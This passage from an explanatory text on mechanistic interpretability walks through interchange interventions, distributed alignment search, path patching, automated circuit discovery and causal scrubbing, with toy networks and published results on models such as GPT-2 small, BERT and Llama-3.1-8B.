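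Trained networks usually have far too many inputs for that, so IIA is an estimate from a sample. It is also a weaker condition than abstraction because the swaps insert only values the network produces on real inputs, and IIA compares only the final outputs. *PLOT* (2026) accordingly treats a high IIA as support for an alignment on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the score ignores the algorithm's other variables and its causal graph, and that someone has to propose a complete algorithm before studying the network. Theorists have not agreed on what to measure instead, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) finds no consensus about which of several closely related definitions suits which situation.

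### Distributed alignment search

Networks needn't store each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden neurons. The network receives two bits, p and q, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its neurons hold

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

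and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ holds p. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm replaces the base's p with 1 and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The total is 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the alignment fails.

The information about p is spread over both neurons. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the network has rotated its two inputs by that angle. Reversing the rotation recovers them, since 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p and 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁ equals q. If the researcher swaps the combination that equals p and leaves the other unchanged, the total becomes 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted. Each combination of neurons corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis per neuron.

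Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. Let h_b and h_s be a layer's activations on the base and the source, written as lists of numbers, and let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces h_b with

h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).

This gives the activations the source's values along the k directions and keeps the base's values along all others. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer and k, although a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many directions each variable needs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) observes that researchers commonly treat a good fit as sufficient evidence for the algorithm. However, a search that is too flexible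 can fit an algorithm the network doesn't use, as a later section discusses.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on small networks trained on hierarchical equality. A part of the network with no effect on the output would score about 50%, because the base and the source have the same left verdict about half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. For the algorithm with both verdicts, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron alignment closest to the DAS solution reached 73%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step, scored about 50%, although it solves the task just as well. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used to fit the directions.

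A perfect score can still be misleading about what a network has stored. In the addition example, a group of neurons might hold a and b separately, and the network might add them later. Swapping the whole group would transfer both numbers and produce 12, just as it would if the group held their sum.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a case of this in BERT, a language model they analysed on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm stores whether one word implies the other and whether the sentences contain a negation, and its IIA reached 100% in the ninth layer. But within the directions that supposedly held the relation between the words, they could also swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% to 98%, so BERT had stored the two words rather than their relation. In the equality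 networks, the same check for the identity of the first object scored about 50%, so those networks do seem to compute whether the objects are equal and discard the objects themselves.

### What month is six months after August?

Language models arrange their representations of the months in a circle, so they might do calendar arithmetic by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The model gets 82% of month questions right when the answer is at most a year ahead.

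One experiment used DAS on the activations at the last position in the prompt. For example, it took the starting month from "six months after October" and inserted it into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, the IIA for these swaps was above 95%. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while that for the answer rose to 100%. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the starting month with the number of months to add.

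These swaps don't show whether the combined value is a month or a number. For six months after August, it could be "February" or 14 (8 for August plus 6), which a later step could turn into February. Both guesses predict the same output for every swap between two month questions. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped values between different tasks. When they moved the value from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Questions with the answer "March" but different sums, 3 and 15, led to different numbers, which wouldn't have happened if the model had stored only the month.

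Swaps in the other direction also worked. Moving the value from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and over many such swaps the model did about as well as it normally does on months. So Llama seems to do ordinary addition and then convert the sum. The 60% figure includes errors in which the model outputs 114 instead of the expected 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds digit for such small sums. The remaining cases, up to 40%, don't fit the prediction.

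The method also helped locate mistakes. On month questions that the model got wrong, moving the intermediate value into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. For twenty months after October, for example, the correct sum is 30. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

### Pairs that separate rival mechanisms

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models look up facts in a prompt. They designed their inputs so that each of three rival explanations predicts a different output. In one base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

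The researchers moved the model's activations at the end of the source question into the base. If the activations hold the position of the relevant clause, the model should answer "jam", because the source question is about the second clause, which in the base is about jam. If they hold the name in the question, Ann, the model should answer "ale". If they hold a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

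Earlier studies had mostly supported the positional explanation, in some cases using only two or three clauses. With 20 clauses, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There, the model's answers clustered loosely around the correct position, and the name or the pointer helped determine which clause it used. They found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models. For one of them, Gemma-2-2b-it, they fitted a formula combining all three mechanisms and compared its predictions with the model's output probabilities after swaps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

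"Pie" was ambiguous because it was also the source's answer, so the swap might have moved a finished answer instead of a pointer. A further test used new sources whose answer, such as "cod", appeared nowhere in the base. If the activations held a finished answer, the model should output "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to point to. The model did not output "cod" after a swap at the layer in question, but it did after a swap one layer later, which rules out the explanation that it suppresses words missing from the prompt.

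### Averages that hide partial success

An intermediate IIA, such as 78%, could mean either that the algorithm is roughly right on all inputs or that it is exactly right on some and wrong on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two cases.

Li, Tan and colleagues call two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the algorithm, swaps in both directions give the output that the algorithm predicts. They draw a graph with a dot for each input and a line between every two consistent inputs. A group in which every dot has a line to every other is called a clique, and the algorithm matches the network exactly for all swaps within it. Finding the largest clique is generally NP-hard, so they use a quick approximate search and accept groups with at least 98% of the possible lines. They then train a classifier to predict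 which group a new input belongs to.

Their clearest example is a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate a formula about six symbols. The formula makes three comparisons between symbols, with results o₁, o₂ and o₃, and returns (o₁ and o₂) or o₃. The model reached 99.7% accuracy, but it could have done so by computing (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) instead, which always gives the same answer.

They deliberately started with a crude guess, that a certain direction in layer 7 holds the final answer. Its IIA was about 78%. The graph split the inputs into those where o₁ and o₂ are both true and the rest. Swaps within a group nearly always matched the prediction, while swaps between groups often failed.

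This happens because the direction holds only o₃. If o₁ and o₂ are not both true, the final answer equals o₃, so the test can't distinguish the two. If they are both true, the answer is "true" whatever the direction holds, so the high score in that group is trivial. The 78% is also about what we would expect if the comparisons are independent and each is true half the time. When the source's o₃ is true, the network and the prediction both give "true". When it is false, they match only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in the base as in the source, which happens with probability (¼)² + (¾)² = 62.5%. The expected IIA is therefore ½ + ½ × 62.5%, or about 81%.

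Li, Tan and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable. DAS found a direction that encoded this variable almost perfectly, and an earlier direction with a middling score. Regrouping the inputs for the earlier direction isolated o₁. They concluded that the model computes (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ rather than the equivalent formula.

The same method reproduced the finding about position in Gemma-2-2B, this time with ten clauses. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with the positional explanation. Nearly all the inputs in the consistent group asked about one of the first three clauses or the last one. When a classifier sorted new inputs by the position of the clause they asked about, swaps within the consistent group had an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%, so the clause's position doesn't fully determine which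 inputs fit the positional explanation.

A high score within a group can also be weak evidence, because swaps within the group may not be expected to change the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Tan and colleagues looked for directions that hold the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. The IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% for swaps between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping between cities that share a language should leave the answer unchanged, so directions that held nothing relevant would also pass. Li, Tan and colleagues conclude that the directions don't represent language in general. In the Gemma example, by contrast, the consistent group includes questions about different positions, so swaps there can change the predicted answer.

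The method needs a task and a candidate algorithm to start from, and the experiments mostly concern algorithms with one variable. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) joins several partial algorithms into one that fits the network better than any of them alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed this approach with their three mechanisms.

### Training a network to pass

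Designers who know which algorithm they want can also train the network to pass this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this method, called interchange intervention training. In the addition example, the network learns to output 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 12 when the chosen node takes its value from (4, 5, 7). The algorithm supplies the target for each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error both with and without swaps. DAS also reduces the error on swaps but adjusts only the directions, so it searches for the algorithm in a trained network instead of training the network to implement it.

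If the error on swaps reaches zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) relies on this guarantee for a network that forecasts blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. The guarantee applies only to the inputs and swaps included in the error, so a network could still differ from the algorithm on others.

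The method also requires someone to write down the algorithm and work out its intermediate values for each training input. That is easy for addition, but much harder for a skill nobody can specify. Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or training loss designed around interpretability.

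## How does path patching test which route information takes?

When an experimenter overwrites an activation, every later part of the model that reads it receives the new value. If the output changes, at least one of those parts contributed to the change, but the experiment doesn't show which. If the output stays the same, either those parts don't use the activation or their effects cancel out.

A small network takes two numbers, u and v, as input. Node A copies u, node B computes v − A, and the output is A + B. A therefore affects the output both directly and through B. On the input (2, 7), A is 2, B is 5 and the output is 7. Now suppose we replace A's value with 5, its value on another input.

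| Where A's value becomes 5 | A as the output reads it | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Everywhere | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Only on the edge to the output | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only on the edge to B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Replacing A everywhere leaves the output at 7 because A affects it by two routes and the effects cancel. Path patching can measure each effect separately by changing what A sends along chosen routes and leaving the other routes alone. Here, the direct effect is +3 and the effect through B is −3. These add up to the total effect of zero because this network only adds and subtracts. In a network with multiplication or thresholds, the separate effects may not add up to the total.

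### Giving each path its own copy of the input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They first unroll, or "treeify", the graph: any node with several readers gets a separate copy for each reader, and the copying continues until every copy of the input starts exactly one path. In the small network, A has two readers, so A and u each get two copies, and the formula becomes

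y = u₁ + (v₁ − u₂),

where u₁ starts the direct path and u₂ starts the path through B. If u₁ and u₂ are equal, the output is the same as before. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a reference input and a counterfactual input.
2. State which paths are supposed to matter.
3. Feed the reference input to those paths and the counterfactual input to all the others.
4. Compare the output with the network's normal output on the reference input.

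If the claim is right, the output doesn't change. For the network in the first section, where A = f₀(x) + x and y = f₁(A) + A, the unrolled formula is

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Changing x₃ alone tests whether f₁ ignores f₀'s output. Overwriting that output everywhere would also change the route that starts at x₁.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all the supposedly unimportant paths the same counterfactual input, which can affect whether a claim passes the test. Suppose the claim is that u doesn't matter at all. If both copies of u become 5, the output is still 5 + (7 − 5) = 7 and the claim passes. If one becomes 5 and the other 9, the output is 5 + (7 − 9) = 3 and the claim fails. Their test therefore counts a set of paths as unimportant if the paths' effects cancel out, and they warn that this cancellation may depend on the dataset.

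Unrolling a large network completely is rarely practical. Each layer that adds its result to its input doubles the number of paths, because information can go through the layer or around it. GPT-2 small has 24 such layers, which makes about 17 million paths even without separating the attention heads. Miller and colleagues omitted experiments on the unrolled graph for this reason. Researchers more often patch single edges, which changes what one node sends to another but doesn't separate the routes that share that edge.

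### Necessity and sufficiency

An experimenter tests whether a set of paths is necessary by patching those paths and checking whether the behaviour breaks. They test whether the set is sufficient by patching all the other paths and checking whether the behaviour remains. A narrow, local reason, as defined in the first section, is a claim that a set of paths is sufficient.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree if a network has redundant parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, changing any one vote never changes the result, so no single voter is necessary. Any three voters are sufficient, so an explanation that names only three passes a sufficiency test perfectly. Such a test can therefore show that the named paths are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the explanation is complete.

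### The circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name in 99.3% of 100,000 generated prompts, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all the prompts.

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues made a counterfactual with three unrelated names. The prompt about Anna giving the ball to Tom, for example, might become "When Paul and Rita went to the park, Lucy gave the ball to". The grammar is the same, but neither of the first two names is the right answer. They then measured how much each attention head directly affects a chosen later part, the receiver:

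1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the head set to its counterfactual value and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

Holding the other heads fixed rules out any route through them. The MLPs are recomputed, so a route from the head through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which parts the experimenter treats as intermediate steps.

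The search started with the final output as the receiver and worked backwards. Patching any of three heads greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name. These "name movers" attend mainly to the right name and copy it to the output. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and patching them increased the model's preference for the right name.

The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which help determine where in the sentence a head attends. Four heads turned out to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. To find out what information these four heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced their whole output with values from altered prompts. Their output carried both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Reversing the identity reduced the average logit gap from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position reduced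 it to −0.99, so position matters more. Reversing both made the gap −3.16, favoring the wrong name almost as strongly as the original gap had favored the right one.

Tracing the circuit back another step revealed heads that detect the repeated name. The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

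This account suggests that repeating both names would confuse the model. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom had a good day. Anna gave the ball to", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about Anna instead of Tom, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

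### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let F(M) be the whole model's average logit gap and F(C) the gap when only the circuit C is intact. Wang and colleagues proposed three checks.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which gives the 87% score discussed earlier.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. One circuit alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because if we remove all its heads from both C and M, C has nothing left while M still answers correctly using the other circuit.

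A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a search for subsets with large differences found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap.

Minimality requires every head to make a noticeable difference once some suitable set of other heads is removed. Every head met this requirement, although for some the difference was only about 1% of the original gap.

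A smaller circuit without several of these heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would not have revealed that anything was missing. But even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5%. They path patched the damaged model, found that other heads had taken over, and added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They guessed that the model had learned this redundancy because its training used dropout. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resampled individual heads in models of various sizes and families, and found that compensation is common in later layers but usually incomplete.

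*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. Patching one path at a time in the intact model has the same limitation. To address this, the paper measures each component's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and looks for components whose effect grows.

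It's less clear that backups really switch on. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that pushes down the word the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, this head has less to push down, so it does less harm and some of the lost performance returns. The paper found that the backup name movers compensate differently.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is generally the release of an opposition that was there all along. They gradually moved a component's signal from its normal value to its value on a paired prompt with the opposite answer. If a backup switched on when the signal failed, it should do nothing until some threshold. If it always opposed the signal, its contribution should change in proportion:

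contribution = own effect + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. A negative γ means that the component opposes the signal. Suppose its own effect is 2 and γ is −2. The component contributes 0 when the signal is normal and 2 when the signal is gone, so it looks like a dormant backup even though nothing has switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream components on a true-or-false task in four language models, and 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, all with a negative γ, and the other three remain unexplained. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit the intermediate strengths.

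### How much do the proposed paths explain?

Wang and colleagues used path patching mainly to find heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to score an explanation:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths patched) / (average change with every path patched).

They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads. If a text starts with "Nathan" and later contains "N", the model can predict "athan". In the standard explanation, a first-layer head records, at each position, the piece of text just before it. A second-layer head then finds the position where the recorded piece matches the current one, and copies the text at that position. For the baseline, they patched only the paths through the two second-layer heads that seem to do this.

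The paths in the standard explanation accounted for 28.2% of those heads' effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths from first-layer heads that look at the current piece of text rather than an earlier one, which raised the share to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent pieces instead of one raised it to 55.2%.

To find what was still missing, they looked at the words where patching had changed the predictions most. One of the two heads also seemed to raise the probability of words that had already appeared, regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths needed for this raised the score to 73.5%. The standard explanation described part of what the heads do but left out most of their effect.

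One path patching experiment examined how GPT-2 small continues phrases like "The organization estimates that 40-". Paths through two of the model's 144 heads accounted for 72.8% of the effect of changing the number, and eight heads accounted for 98.0%. Every counterfactual prompt also contained a number, so the experiment isolated the heads that use the particular number. Adding noise to the input of two other heads made the model less likely to continue with any number, while patching in a different number hardly changed that probability. Those heads may help the model recognise that a number is present.

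Like ARC in the vault example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest checking after training whether a behaviour still has the same explanation, even if the outputs look unchanged.

### Searching for edges automatically

Finding circuits by hand is slow, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value arriving along each incoming edge in turn with the value from a counterfactual prompt. If this increases the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

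One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It did less well on the indirect-object circuit. With the logit gap as the score, it missed the heads that make the correct name less likely, because removing them improves the score. With the difference in output probabilities as the score, it found them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also report that in one case the results depended on the order in which ACDC tried the edges.

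ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effects of all edges at once. The method multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output score responds to a small change in that activation. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this requires only two forward passes and one backward pass.

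The estimate can fail if the response isn't linear. It is useless if the score is the difference from the original output probabilities, because that difference is zero, its minimum, in the unmodified model. All the gradients there are therefore zero, and every edge seems irrelevant.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the computation in another way, by using a faster method to discard heads that look irrelevant before running path patching on the rest. The first step removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than ordinary path patching in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The resulting circuits recovered 70% of the models' performance on average, compared with 76% for ordinary path patching. In one Python task, a circuit found by the faster method alone did better than the path-patched circuit, even though it lacked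 more than a quarter of that circuit's heads. Andersen and colleagues take this as a sign that a task may not have a single correct minimal circuit.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Later work has tested whether circuits still work on prompts and answers other than those used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted indirect-object circuits from prompts with different name orders. In one set of results, a circuit found on prompts that mention the recipient first scored 0.87 on those prompts but only 0.54 on prompts that mention the recipient second. A circuit found on recipient-second prompts scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two kinds of prompt.

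*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time while reproducing none of its errors, so overall agreement is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit and three automatically found circuits matched at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, with the hand-made circuit at 15.2%. But on the Python task, one automatically found circuit matched only about two thirds of the correct answers and a slightly larger share of the errors.

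Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-made circuit was missing. They restored 63 omitted contributions, each from one head at one word position. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

Path patching showed how the restored parts lead to errors. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. Zhang and colleagues patched the change in the four steering heads' output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. This alone reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

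Some of the misleading information came from the object in the sentence. Replacing the object-related information with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object led the circuit to choose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When the replacement was repeated with the steering heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence on the choice of name therefore passes through the steering heads.

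## How does causal scrubbing test a whole explanation at once?

Path patching tests which routes matter, and interchange interventions test what information one part of a network holds. A full explanation makes both kinds of claim about many parts, and claims that look nearly right when tested separately can fail when tested together. Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to give a whole explanation a single score. The method makes every activation replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, all in the same run, and measures how much worse the network performs.

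### Two graphs and a map

Redwood Research calls a precisely stated explanation a hypothesis and writes it as (G, I, c).

- G is a computational graph of the network. It usually includes a last step that compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss.
- I is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes are features a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3".
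- c is a map that matches each node of I with its own node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have an arrow between the matching nodes.

Any node or arrow of G without a match in I is unimportant, according to the hypothesis.

In the toy network from the first section, A checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, B checks the second, and D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. The interpretation has matching nodes A′, B′ and D′, but none for C. The only arrow from an input to A′ comes from the first number, so under the hypothesis A ignores the other two numbers. Similarly, B ignores everything except the second.

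Causal scrubbing only tests whether two inputs are interchangeable at a node of G when the matching node of I has the same value on both. The map c doesn't specify which activation of A stands for "true", so the test is weaker than a check of causal abstraction, which needs a rule for translating activations into values.

Researchers may redraw G before matching it with I, as long as it still computes the same function. For example, they can split an activation a into a predicted value φ and a remainder, a = φ + (a − φ), and test whether only φ matters. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. If a network's loss is always zero, for instance, someone could redraw the whole calculation as the constant zero, which leaves no mechanism to explain.

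### Working backwards from the output

The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A′ is true for both inputs. If the hypothesis is right, A sends D an equivalent signal for both, so A's activation on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation on (5, 6, 7). The inputs are also interchangeable at D, because each has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places, but not at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

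The algorithm applies this reasoning from the output back to the input. A node's parents are the nodes that feed into it.

1. Draw a random reference input and keep its right answer for scoring.
2. For each important parent of the current node, draw a random input that agrees with the current reference input on the parent's feature. This becomes the reference input for that parent.
3. For the unimportant parents of the current node, draw one random input without any restriction, and give them all the activations they have on it.
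4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at each important parent until every path reaches the input. Then compute the output from the replaced values and score it against the answer from step 1.

The experimenter does this for many reference inputs and averages the results. One run on (5, 6, 7) might go as follows.

| Part of the network | What its replacement input must have | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | A number greater than 3 in the first two places, like (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
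| A | A first number greater than 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | A second number of 3 or less, like (8, 0, 4) | (7, 2, 5) |
| C | Anything | (1, 3, 2) |
| The numbers A should ignore | Anything | (2, 9, 6) |
| The numbers B should ignore | Anything | (6, 5, 1) |

Node A receives 4, 9 and 6, and node B receives 6, 2 and 1. A's check succeeds, B's fails, and D outputs "true", which is the right answer for (5, 6, 7). The network has received none of the original three numbers in its original position. B's check succeeded on the original input, but its failure here doesn't change the output because A's check succeeds.

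Now suppose A checks both numbers itself and B always sends "false". The network still gives the same answers as before on every input. If the reference input is (1, 2, 5), the right answer is "false". The algorithm gives A a first number of 3 or less, but takes the second number from an unrestricted random input. If that number is 9, A sends "true" and the network gives the wrong answer. Over many runs, such errors give the hypothesis a poor score.

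Chan and colleagues describe the same procedure in terms of probability distributions. At each node of the interpretation, the parents' features keep the joint distribution they have on ordinary inputs. For example, if both checks succeed on 30% of the dataset, then in 30% of scrubbed runs A and B receive inputs on which both checks should succeed. The inputs at the ends of the different paths are otherwise as random as possible, meaning they have the maximum entropy that constraint allows. Any other correlation between them disappears, including any that the network may have been using.

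### The share of loss recovered

To turn the result into a percentage, Redwood Research compares the scrubbed network's loss with two reference points:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_normal).

L_normal is the loss of the untouched network, so a score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, which makes them unrelated to the right answers. A hypothesis scores 0% if the scrubbed network's loss equals L_random. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%, so they aren't literally fractions of the behaviour.

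A vague hypothesis can easily score 100%. Suppose a network classifies strings as balanced or unbalanced, and the hypothesis is only that its final output represents whether the string is balanced. Causal scrubbing then replaces each output only with the output for a string that has the same correct answer, which leaves the average loss unchanged. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements and have more ways to fail. Researchers therefore have to weigh the score against how specific the hypothesis is, and Chan and colleagues offer no formula for that.

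### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that its researchers had already studied by other means. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It was right on 99.99% of the random strings in the test.

One way to do this task is to read the string from right to left, adding 1 for each ")" and subtracting 1 for each "(". The string is balanced if the total never drops below 0 and finishes at 0. The string "())" finishes at 1, so it fails. The string "())(" finishes at 0, but its total drops to −1 at the first step, so it fails too.

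The researchers thought the network did something similar, and they divided their explanation into three claims.

1. Three heads send the important information directly to the output. Two "counting heads" check whether the string starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each parenthesis. A "nesting head" checks whether the total ever drops below 0.
2. The counting heads use only their input at the first parenthesis. The important information there is whether that parenthesis is "(", and what share of the whole string is "(". A head in the first layer computes the share.
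3. The nesting head uses its input at every position, and all that matters at each one is whether the total has dropped below 0 there.

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

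The score falls as the explanation gets more specific. With all three claims, one output can depend on up to 51 different strings, 42 of which feed the nesting head. The losses of 0.53 and 0.68 for the two partial explanations sum to about the final loss of 1.22.

An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and recovered 88%. The omission is easy to miss, because any string that starts with ")" and has equal counts fails the nesting test anyway. The researchers had other evidence that the counting heads respond to the first parenthesis, and adding the check to the claim raised the score to 93%. They say that without this comparison, they could not have known from the 88% score that anything was missing.

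Another test of claim 2 gave the counting heads the first-layer head's activation from a random string. The network still recovered 84% of the loss, compared with 88% when the activation came from a string that agreed on the relevant test. The difference is statistically significant and supports the claim that the head matters. But scrambling this central part of the explanation lowered the score by only four points, so an explanation can score in the eighties and still contain a serious mistake.

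Claim 3 is a harsh test because the nesting head reacts to a problem at any position. Each position's activation comes from its own string, and one misleading activation among dozens can make the head signal "unbalanced". In the first version, which recovered only 77%, the first-layer head attended only to the current position and later ones. The real head also attends slightly to earlier positions, and allowing for this raised the score to 84%.

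The complete explanation captures information that the network uses, but its score of 72% sounds more impressive than it is. About 26% of the test strings are balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, which is 87% of the loss recovered. The scrubbed network does worse than this constant guess on loss, but it does better on accuracy, with 82% against the 74% that comes from always answering "unbalanced". The scrubbed network's answers remain very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Shuffling equally confident answers produces the very high loss at the 0% mark.

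The researchers also identified something the explanation may have missed. For about half of the strings that failed only the nesting test, one of the counting heads still signaled "unbalanced", which the explanation doesn't predict. Some evidence suggested that another head detects nesting failures and passes the information to this counting head, along a route that claim 2 treats as unimportant.

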